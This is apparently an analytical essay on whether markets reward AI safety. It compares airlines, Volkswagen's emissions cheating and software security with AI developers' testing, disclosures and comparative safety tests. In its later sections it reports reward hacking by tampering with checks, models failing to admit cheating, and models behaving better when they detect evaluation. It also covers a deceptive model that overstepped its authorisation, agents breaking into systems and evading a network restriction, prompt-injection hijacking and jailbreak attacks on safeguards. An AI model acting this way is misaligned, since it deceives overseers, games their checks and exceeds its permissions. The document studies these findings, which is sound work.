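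The two studies differ more in their interpretations than in their numbers. If 31 of Mitchell and Maloney's 56 crashes cost the airline $7.3 million each and the rest cost nothing, the average is about $4 million, close to Borenstein and Zimmerman's figure. But if a crash kills 100 people and society values each life at only $1 million, $4.8 million in lost goodwill is less than 5% of the value of the lives lost. Insurance covers most of an airline's other direct costs, so reputation alone gives it much too little reason to prevent crashes.

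In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large share-price movements after accidents. They attributed these to investors who treat airline shares as short-term investments, and did not think even the price falls gave airlines a direct motive to improve safety.

The two small airlines that supporters of market discipline often cite are ambiguous evidence for it. Air Florida went out of business after one of its planes hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River in 1982, and ValuJet suffered badly after a crash in the Everglades in 1996. But the federal regulator grounded ValuJet for about three months, so its losses did not come only from passengers avoiding it. Brookings' *Airlines Are Safer Than Ever* also notes that ValuJet re-emerged as AirTran, and a company can sometimes escape a bad reputation by changing its name.

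### What airlines owe to regulation

Flying has become much safer since 1978, when the government deregulated the economic side of air travel but went on certifying aircraft, licensing pilots and inspecting maintenance. Advocates of free markets often cite this record as proof that competition and safety go together. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety* makes this argument, though it acknowledges that only the economic side was deregulated. The record shows that price competition need not make flying more dangerous when firm safety rules stay in place, but it is little evidence of what competition would do without them.

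Nobody can tell from the crash studies exactly how much regulation contributed to safety, because every airline in them had to meet the federal minimum. The studies measure the extra incentive that markets add. Even that incentive depends partly on government, because official investigators examine the wreckage and publish the cause, which helps passengers and investors blame the right company. Most AI failures receive no such investigation, and a customer who hears that an AI agent has deleted a database may not know whether to blame the developer, the company that adapted the model or the person who gave it access.

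Savage, an economist who studies transport safety, writes that safety is arguably the most important quality in aviation, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly. This may be because advertisements about crashes would scare passengers away from flying altogether. AI developers seem more willing to advertise safety, but their customers have no record as good as aviation's crash data to check the claims against.

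### Volkswagen's hidden emissions

Unlike airlines, whose safety failures endanger their own customers, Volkswagen's diesel cars mainly endangered other people, in a way no driver could notice. From 2008 the company sold cars with software that detected official emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road the software turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

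Customers had no reason to complain, because they got the power and fuel economy they had paid for, and fully working controls would have made the cars more expensive or less convenient. Competition on visible features therefore worked against the hidden one, as when *k* is negative in the formula for by-products.

Researchers discovered the problem almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, wanted evidence that carmakers could sell cleaner diesels in Europe, as they seemed to be doing in America. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who drove three diesel cars in 2013 with emissions-measuring equipment in the back. A BMW mostly met the limit. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. When California's regulator followed up, Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year. It admitted the truth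 in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health*, used a model of how pollution spreads and affects health to estimate that the excess pollution had caused about 59 early deaths in the United States by then. Alexander and Schwandt (2022), in *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, compared health records from places with more or fewer of the rigged cars. Where the cars raised total exhaust pollution by 10%, the rate of low birth weight rose by 1.9% and acute asthma attacks among children rose by 8%. Nobody could have traced a particular child's asthma attack to a particular car, so the victims could not have warned buyers or sued.

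Volkswagen eventually paid more than €30 billion in fines, settlements and repairs. Most of the punishment came from courts and regulators. In 2016, the first full year after the scandal, the group sold more vehicles worldwide than any other carmaker.

An AI model could defeat a safety test in much the same way if it detected the test and behaved better during it, perhaps without anyone at the developer intending it. The remedy in Volkswagen's case was to measure the cars in ordinary traffic. The equivalent for AI is to examine records of real use, which the developer usually controls.

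### When one company's scandal hurts its rivals

*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) found that Volkswagen's emissions scandal hurt the other German carmakers too. BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost an estimated 76,000 or so sales in the United States over the following year, worth around $5.2 billion. Public sentiment towards these brands also worsened. American buyers apparently judged "German engineering" as a whole, and BMW suffered even though its car had done well in the road test.

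Klein and Leffler expected an industry to share the damage when customers cannot identify the firm at fault. Here the damage spread even though Volkswagen had admitted fault. Shared damage gives companies a reason to monitor one another, but only if they can see what their rivals are doing. Carmakers could buy a Volkswagen and test its exhaust. An AI developer can likewise probe a rival's public model, but it can't see how much testing the rival did or what happens inside the rival's laboratories. The AI industry's incidents in 2026 made it a practical question whether buyers also judge AI developers as a group.

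### Software security as a market for lemons

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) applied Akerlof's argument to software. Buyers have no reason to believe a vendor's claim that its product is secure, so they won't pay extra for security. Software markets also tend to reward whoever attracts users first, so vendors can rationally release a product early and fix it in later versions.

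Anderson distinguished this from harm to third parties. Computer users might spend $100 on software that protects their own machine, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop criminals from using that machine to attack someone else's.

Later evidence suggests that the lemons problem is real but does not fully describe the software market, because investors and vendors respond once an outsider has made a particular flaw visible. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value when someone announced a security flaw in its product. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora and colleagues (2010) found that publishing a flaw made the vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

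This rewards vendors for fixing flaws that others find, and only indirectly for writing code with fewer flaws. A vendor with few published flaws may have excellent code, or it may have too few users to attract attackers.

Outside researchers likewise publish ways to get around an AI model's safeguards, and developers then try to block them. Developers have an advantage over the software vendors of 2001 because they can update a model on their own servers for every customer at once. But a security flaw in ordinary software usually has a definite location, and a programmer can correct it and check the fix. A model trained to refuse a harmful request may still answer the same request when it is worded differently.

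### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

If buyers cannot check quality, a trusted outsider could check it for them. In the early years of online shopping, several organisations offered this service by selling seals of approval to websites. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared sites with and without seals, using automated tests for problems such as spyware and junk mail. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known provider, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

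Edelman argues that this happened because TRUSTe did little to verify the sites it certified. A dubious site may gain much more from a seal than a well-known shop, which visitors already trust, so it has more reason to buy one if it can pass the checks. Visitors would then do better to ignore the seal than to rely on it. The result held when Edelman looked only at more complex commercial sites, so differences between shops and hobby pages do not fully explain it.

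In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual checks in more than 1,000 cases. Visitors can't tell how carefully a certifier has checked a website, so the quality of certification is hidden too. Certifiers are also paid by the websites they judge, a conflict of interest that an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested directly.

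Los Angeles avoided both problems because county inspectors visited every restaurant. Restaurants could not choose a more lenient inspector, and clean ones did not need to apply for an A.

### What an AI safety grade would need

The hygiene cards came closest to making competition reward a property that customers could not inspect. Conditions were favourable because dirty kitchens make the customer ill, inspectors checked all restaurants against the same list of violations, and diners saw the result while deciding where to eat.

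Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that standardised disclosures could create similar incentives for AI, with insurers, auditors, large purchasers and investors all using the same information. They do not claim that market forces alone would protect society. The restaurant evidence supports their argument about harm to buyers, at least if somebody can define the standard, which is easier for kitchens than for AI. A restaurant lost five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches, and neither hazard changes much from year to year. A new AI model may fail in ways that nobody thought to put on the list. Erlei and colleagues note in *When Life Gives You AI* that most of the evidence that disclosure works comes from experience goods that are comparatively simple to regulate.

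Sellers may also raise a grade without improving the quality it is meant to measure. When American states published death rates for heart surgery, some hospitals and surgeons appear to have avoided the sickest patients, and one study that Ho and colleagues cite concluded that publishing the rates left society worse off. Similarly, an AI developer could lower its measured failure rate by training its model to refuse difficult medical or legal questions that it would usually have answered correctly.

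Even a perfectly accurate grade for misuse resistance would probably influence buyers less than the hygiene cards did. Diners avoid a restaurant with a C to protect themselves, but when a chatbot helps fraudsters, the victims are mostly strangers to the company that bought it.

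## What the record shows about AI developers' testing effort

No outsider regularly records how thoroughly AI developers test their models, whereas county inspectors visited every restaurant in Los Angeles. Most of what the public knows about testing effort comes from the developers' own documents, testers the developers invited, and people who talked to journalists.

### Reports of rushed tests in 2025

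In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in a new model, compared with months in earlier years. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

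Both accounts may be true. Testing time is a poor measure of effort, because a thousand automated tests running at once can cover more in a weekend than a small team covers in a month. But automated tests mostly look for failures someone has already thought of, and people may need weeks to find the others.

A month later, CNBC reported that OpenAI had run some safety tests of its o1 model on versions earlier than the one it released. The company said those versions were nearly final and the later changes were too small to matter. Customers could not check this because they never had access to the earlier versions.

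Outsiders can see when a system card is late or missing, but they can learn that tests took only four days only if someone involved reveals it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card (Google's name for a system card) about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

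### What developers disclose now

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and surveys them as well. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the latest survey.

One question is whether the company released the version of its flagship model that it had put through the final safety tests, which was the issue with o1. According to the institute's records, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did. Google made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests, and acknowledged that the model card did not mention them.

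The survey also includes a question about the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. Two companies' answers are published, and both chose "more than two weeks", although the options also included more than three weeks and more than five. If they chose the most accurate option, neither company gave any outside evaluator more than three weeks of continuous access. That is 15 working days, fewer than the 20 in SecureBio's standard.

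The companies gave even less information about staff. When the institute asked roughly how many technical employees worked on each safety team, one company answered "10+", while others named their teams without giving numbers. OpenAI disclosed that outside evaluators had finished their work only after many of its employees had started using the model. The evaluators' results could still help protect customers, but they came too late to prevent harm from the early internal use.

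System cards contain some direct measures of effort. Anthropic reported that nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons, and OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 unpublished virology questions. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral reported no tests of biological or chemical risk for the models the institute examined. A buyer can therefore distinguish a developer that reports a lot of testing from one that reports none. Comparing two developers that both report a lot is much harder, because eleven experts might have worked for a day or a month.

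The institute's reviewers also noted that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm, usually by comparing people who use it with people who don't. Google's safety report on an earlier Gemini model did include preliminary results from one. Customers give developers the least reason to run tests like these, because the trials are slow and expensive and measure a danger to strangers.

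Even a detailed report may not justify its conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, an assessment few customers could have made themselves.

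Developers also sometimes reveal failures that nobody else was likely to find. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. Customers could not have noticed, because their use of the models was not affected.

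### What the two main indexes measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclosed. The average score was 37 in the first edition in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

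The 17-point fall exaggerates the decline in disclosure. Only 9 of the 100 criteria stayed the same, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues made some of the others stricter. They also added developers that disclose little, such as xAI, and only 7 companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Still, some companies had stopped disclosing facts that they used to publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, likewise found that leading developers were disclosing less, and that independent tests did not always confirm what they reported.

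The AI Safety Index covers safety practice more directly. Seven experts grade nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks (a company's published rules for handling dangerous models) and governance. The table compares the July 2026 grades with those of the previous edition, announced in December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

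| Company | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Safety grade, December 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | −14 | C+ | C |
| Google (DeepMind) | −6 | C | C |
| Meta | −29 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D | D− |
| Alibaba | New in 2025 | D− | D− |
| xAI | New in 2025 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | New in 2025 | D | F |
| Mistral | −37 | Not graded | F |

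Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI's average of 2.28, for example, was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. The reviewers also decide for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence within an area.

Both indexes measure disclosure better than they measure effort. Wan and colleagues showed each company its draft score and invited corrections, and scores then rose by almost ten points on average. The companies had clarified or added to their disclosures, which is not evidence that they tested their models more thoroughly. Only a few of the 100 criteria concern safety tests. For example, a developer gets a point for publishing its risk evaluations by the day of release. It loses the point if its system card is late, but can get it for superficial tests published on time.

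The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't always distinguish poor safety work from poor transparency. It also can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume they are telling the truth. A developer that tested thoroughly but published nothing would therefore get a bad grade, while one that exaggerated its testing would get a better grade than it deserved.

In the transparency index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places, so business customers may reward openness more than consumers do. This is only a correlation, and one company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business supplier. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The researchers don't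 expect market forces to improve disclosure in many of the areas where it is weakest.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's 2026 prospectus for its planned public share sale is a different kind of evidence from a system card. US law lets investors sue a company over material false statements or omissions in a prospectus, so exaggerating there is riskier than in a blog post. But the same law gives the company's lawyers a reason to list every risk they can think of, so the prospectus's warnings are less informative than its statements of fact.

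Wang and Soni, covering the prospectus for Reuters, report that Anthropic described the returns on its safety investments as unclear. The company also wrote that it believes in building reliable and secure AI and believes "that the market will reward it". The statements are compatible, because a company can believe that something will pay without being able to show that it does. The statement of belief is weaker evidence, since an investor would find it very hard to prove that Anthropic didn't believe it.

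Anthropic's prospectus warns of unclear returns, which suggests that the company has only weak evidence that customers pay more for safety. Investors would have welcomed clear evidence, and few developers have tried harder to build a reputation for safety. However, cautious lawyers might have wanted such a warning in any case.

Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. The company can thus estimate from its sales records how much revenue an extra month of testing would cost, while the benefit of that testing is uncertain. Anthropic also said that safety work takes a lot of resources and that it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety.

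The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who published a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, notes that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It had also committed to spend several times that on computing. A shortage of cash could hardly have prevented it from hiring more testers that summer, but safety researchers also need chips that could be used to train the next model.

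Anthropic also warned investors that its models may realise they are being evaluated, which significantly limits its ability to assess how safe they are. It said some capabilities may come to light only after customers have a model and something has gone seriously wrong. So even the developer can't be sure how much its testing has improved safety.

### How much computing power goes to safety

Anthropic did not disclose in the prospectus how much it spends on safety research. But according to Wang and Soni, the company had said earlier that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July 2026.

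This is one of the few numbers any leading developer has published about effort rather than results. One criterion in the transparency index covers how a developer divides computing power among its teams, but it is one of 34 criteria on how companies build their models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored 3 points or fewer across all 34.

The 6% figure is the share of Anthropic's research computing power that goes to safety, not the share of its budget or of all its computing power. It also doesn't count staff time. An expert who spends a week trying to get a model to help with a weapon uses very little computing power, whereas training a single experimental model may use a great deal. A company could therefore use a small share of its research computing power for safety and still do a lot of safety work.

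A single week may also be unusual. The share could rise just before a release, when testers are busiest, and fall during a large training run. "Safety work" could also include anything from tests of the next product to research that may become useful in ten years, so the 6% does not measure testing effort specifically.

The figure also doesn't show whether 6% is too little. Gan's race model uses a similar baseline of 5%, but that is a share of all computing power. Buyers would learn more from the trend and the comparison with rivals than from the level. If every developer published this figure each quarter, using the same definition, buyers could at least see who was cutting back.

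### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its models approached certain levels of danger without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. It dropped this promise in February 2026, citing its competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version commits the company only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors are doing.

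There is a serious argument for the change. If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the danger remains and less careful companies lead the field. The careful developer also loses its influence over the rules and the revenue that pays for its safety research. Gan's model gives this argument some support, because in it one developer acting alone reduces the risk much less than all of them acting together. A promise that a company would break under pressure may also be worse than none, because governments might rely on it.

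Critics reply that a promise to pause is most valuable when rivals are racing, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic carry on. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had weakened safety frameworks across the industry. The institute also quotes another reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

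Companies other than Anthropic also changed their rules. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar commitments, and that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that this was happening before governments had replaced the voluntary system with anything durable.

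Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can both keep their word indefinitely without pausing. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each said they wanted the option of a slowdown, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But according to the institute, none offered to go first. They wanted several companies in several countries to stop at the same time, under terms everyone could verify.

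The new policy is better than the old one in some ways. The reviewers still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed in the industry, and credited it for the outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Those reviews can uncover weak arguments, as METR's did. But they can't make Anthropic stop when stopping is expensive, as the old promise was meant to do.

### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra seems to point the other way. The company had planned to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On 28 September it confirmed that it had cancelled the release because the model had done badly in alignment tests.

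Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

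The model was also less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up before a difficult task is finished, and customers would have noticed the improvement. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. The training that improved this visible property probably made a partly hidden one worse, so *k*, as used earlier, was negative here. A developer that cared only about what customers see in the first week might well have released the model.

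But much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI's own customers. If a coding agent deletes files without permission and then denies it, the customer will probably find out eventually and may cancel. Concern for repeat business is therefore enough to explain the decision. The decision would have been better evidence of concern for strangers if the model had been excellent for customers and dangerous only to other people.

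The decision also followed a summer of safety problems at OpenAI. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after testing Astra, the company could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability. After its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs until late August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. That agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but another incident soon after the launch would have been very embarrassing for OpenAI.

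OpenAI may have given up less than the headlines suggested. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the company planned to keep refining the underlying model for later versions, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Jain also stressed that the bar is particularly high for models released to users, which leaves open how high it is for models that only employees use. However, OpenAI says that models since GPT-6 Astra have had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

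In OpenAI's defence, a cancelled launch is more convincing than a promise. Nothing the company had announced forced it to cancel, and it did so just before its yearly developer conference, where it would normally want something new to show. Customers and rivals could see the delay, but not the tests that led to it. A visible delay resembles the unrecoverable spending that Klein and Leffler thought could reassure buyers, but it is an imperfect signal because a company whose model is late for ordinary engineering reasons could also blame safety.

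### Comparing the two decisions

| | Anthropic's pause commitment | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What the company did | Replaced a promise to pause with a promise to consider it | Cancelled a planned release |
| Stated reason | What competitors might do | Deception and overstepping in alignment tests |
| Who would suffer from a failure | Potentially everyone | Mainly customers, sometimes others |
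| Immediate commercial effect | Fewer limits on future releases | A later launch and lost sales |

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted delays for particular models while keeping the freedom to continue if rivals do. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April. OpenAI has loosened its framework, and its leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers. The earlier evidence therefore does not show that OpenAI is careful and Anthropic is not.

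That pattern fits the theory fairly well. A developer that releases a faulty product loses customers, so it has a reason to hold the product back. The promise to pause was meant to prevent disasters that would mostly harm other people, and a company that pauses when its competitors don't bears the whole cost of stopping. But two decisions by two companies can't establish a rule, and other examples from the same year might show a different pattern. In August, for instance, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue.

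### Which motives the record can separate

A developer that delays a model may be protecting its sales, following its founders' convictions, giving in to its staff or trying to avoid regulation. These motives often lead to the same decision. OpenAI had all four reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes a scandal more expensive.

A company's ownership is limited evidence of its founders' values. Mowshowitz reports that a single share, controlled jointly by Anthropic's founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't force the company to spend less on safety, and the founders can't blame them if it spends too little. Customers and rivals still constrain the founders, because the company needs revenue to pay for its computing. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the founders' willingness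 to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the reason may be that investors would dislike that willingness.

Staff have some power because they are expensive and hard to replace. Some are openly worried. Wang and Soni mention Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%. But neither company mentioned staff when it explained its decision, and outsiders rarely hear about arguments that employees win in private.

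The influence of governments is easier to see. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security, so developers know that a government can stop a launch. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the law affected what companies wrote down, but it is much weaker evidence that the law affected how hard they tested.

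The clauses about competitors in the companies' own policies show that competition affects what developers are willing to promise, whatever their reasons for wanting to stay ahead. These clauses look like the clearest sign of commercial pressure, but they don't prove that profit was the motive. A founder who cared only about preventing a catastrophe might also refuse to stop alone, for fear that a more reckless rival would take the lead.

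Behaviour that no customer could reward would be more revealing. Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon filters had been off is a possible example, because it hurt the company's reputation and outsiders might never have discovered the lapse. Honesty would explain the disclosure, but so would the fear that an employee would reveal the lapse first, or that investors would sue over a serious omission once the company had sold them shares.

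## What comparative tests show about misuse resistance and cheating by AI agents

A developer's motives are hard to establish, but its products can be compared with its rivals'. If competition rewarded safety that buyers cannot inspect as it rewards speed, developers with weak safeguards or dishonest agents would lose customers until they caught up, and rival products would reach similarly good results. System cards cannot be used to check whether this has happened, because each developer designs its own tests. Checking requires one body to give the same test to models from several developers.

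A wide spread in the results would not be conclusive either, because some buyers may knowingly accept a less safe product to save money. But buyers can only make that choice if they know which product is less safe, and until 2026 they had few comparisons to go by.

### Gray Swan's cheating test

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security tests, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to get a good score without properly doing the task. For example, an agent might tamper with the checks on a program instead of fixing the program. The customer would then see the checks pass and have no immediate reason to look further.

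The test covers 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst rate is almost 80 times the best. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports double-digit rates for Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai, which release open-weight models (models anyone can download and run).

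Even the lowest cheating rate may be too high for an agent that works all day. Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because ordinary work gives agents many opportunities to cheat. An agent that has 100 opportunities a day and cheats at 0.8% of them has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once that day. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is over 98%. These figures only illustrate how small rates add up, because real opportunities may be less tempting than those in a test.

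The rates also come from only 25 scenarios, which limits how far they generalize. A rate of 0.8% cannot come from 25 runs, so Gray Swan must have run the scenarios repeatedly. Repetition makes the estimates more precise for those 25 situations but provides little evidence of how the agent would behave in others. This limitation matters more for the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% than for the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%.

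One of Google's two models cheats in one run out of 12, and the other cheats in most runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line of models and to an older generation than Gemini 4 Neon, so either difference might explain the gap. A customer who relied on Google's name could get either model.

### Rankings that depend on the test

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety has a similar test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Anthropic does well and Grok badly on both tests. OpenAI models hold the first four places on Gray Swan's list, but Muse Spark came second on CheatBench, so any OpenAI model in that comparison must have cheated at least 39% of the time. CheatBench's results came out before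 GPT-6.2 Astra, which may explain some of the difference.

Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that customers can sometimes manage cheating by telling the agent to do its own work. Customers are more likely to give that instruction if they know their agent cheats, but they can't reliably find out by asking it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

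UK AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs for each. The Decoder reports that rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%. The test left out the developers with the worst results on the other two lists, so these figures don't show that developers in general are converging, even at a level that isn't very good. UK AISI also concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains its model, and not just on how capable the model is. Honesty is therefore probably not just a by-product of the abilities that customers pay for.

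Rankings change more when the test measures a different hidden property. Gray Swan also hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read, and counted how often an agent was hijacked within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A single safety grade for each company would conceal that Google has some of the best models on one test and the worst listed model on another.

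Gray Swan has commercial interests in the results. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it advertises tests that developers can use before releasing a model. It also sells software that blocks attacks on agents, which alarming results could help it sell. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's models did badly, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. A developer that buys Gray Swan's tests can practise on material like that in the public ones, so its score could improve more than its model's behaviour elsewhere. Models also often detect signs that they are being tested, which may improve their scores.

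### Misuse resistance

Cheating and hijacking mostly harm the customer, at least at first. Misuse mostly harms strangers, so competition should do less to prevent it.

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on the safeguards of models from four developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get each model's reliable help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all the automated attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The attacks simulated someone making little effort, and FAR.AI warns that a model that withstood them is not necessarily secure.

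Every weakness that FAR.AI found was of a known type that other developers already used defences against. The laggards therefore needed only to spend money on existing methods, but by July 2026 competition had not made them do so.

In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese developer's main model, which is open-weight. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten longer tasks where it worked as an agent on turning software flaws into attacks. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. It resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, but not as well as the closed American models.

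Z.ai had published its own results for coding ability, but CAISI found that the company had published none for safeguards or resistance to hijacking. If Z.ai had expected customers to reward these properties, it would have had a reason to measure them and advertise the results, particularly since GLM-5.2 compared well with other open-weight models.

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on, but tested the Chinese models without any, because that is how the Chinese models would run on a buyer's own computers. It did not test Z.ai's online service, which may refuse more requests. The results are therefore a poor guide to how carefully each developer trained its model, but a fair guide to what someone could do with the downloaded model, which matters more for misuse. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, so GLM-5.2's real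 resistance to misuse is lower than CAISI measured.

Two weeks later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 was a Moonshot model about to become open-weight, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. It was less capable than the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so a criminal using the public versions of those models would have got less help than the figures imply.

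A criminal can thus choose between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that doesn't. Because someone refused by one model can try another, a careful developer's safeguards prevent only the harm that criminals cannot do with a rival's model, yet they still annoy the developer's own customers. The public benefits less from these safeguards as the unguarded models improve.

The table puts the main results together. A dash means that the published accounts give no figure.

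| Developer | Cheating | Hijacking | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | – | Withstood FAR.AI's attacks |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (two models) | Close behind Google | Withstood FAR.AI's attacks |
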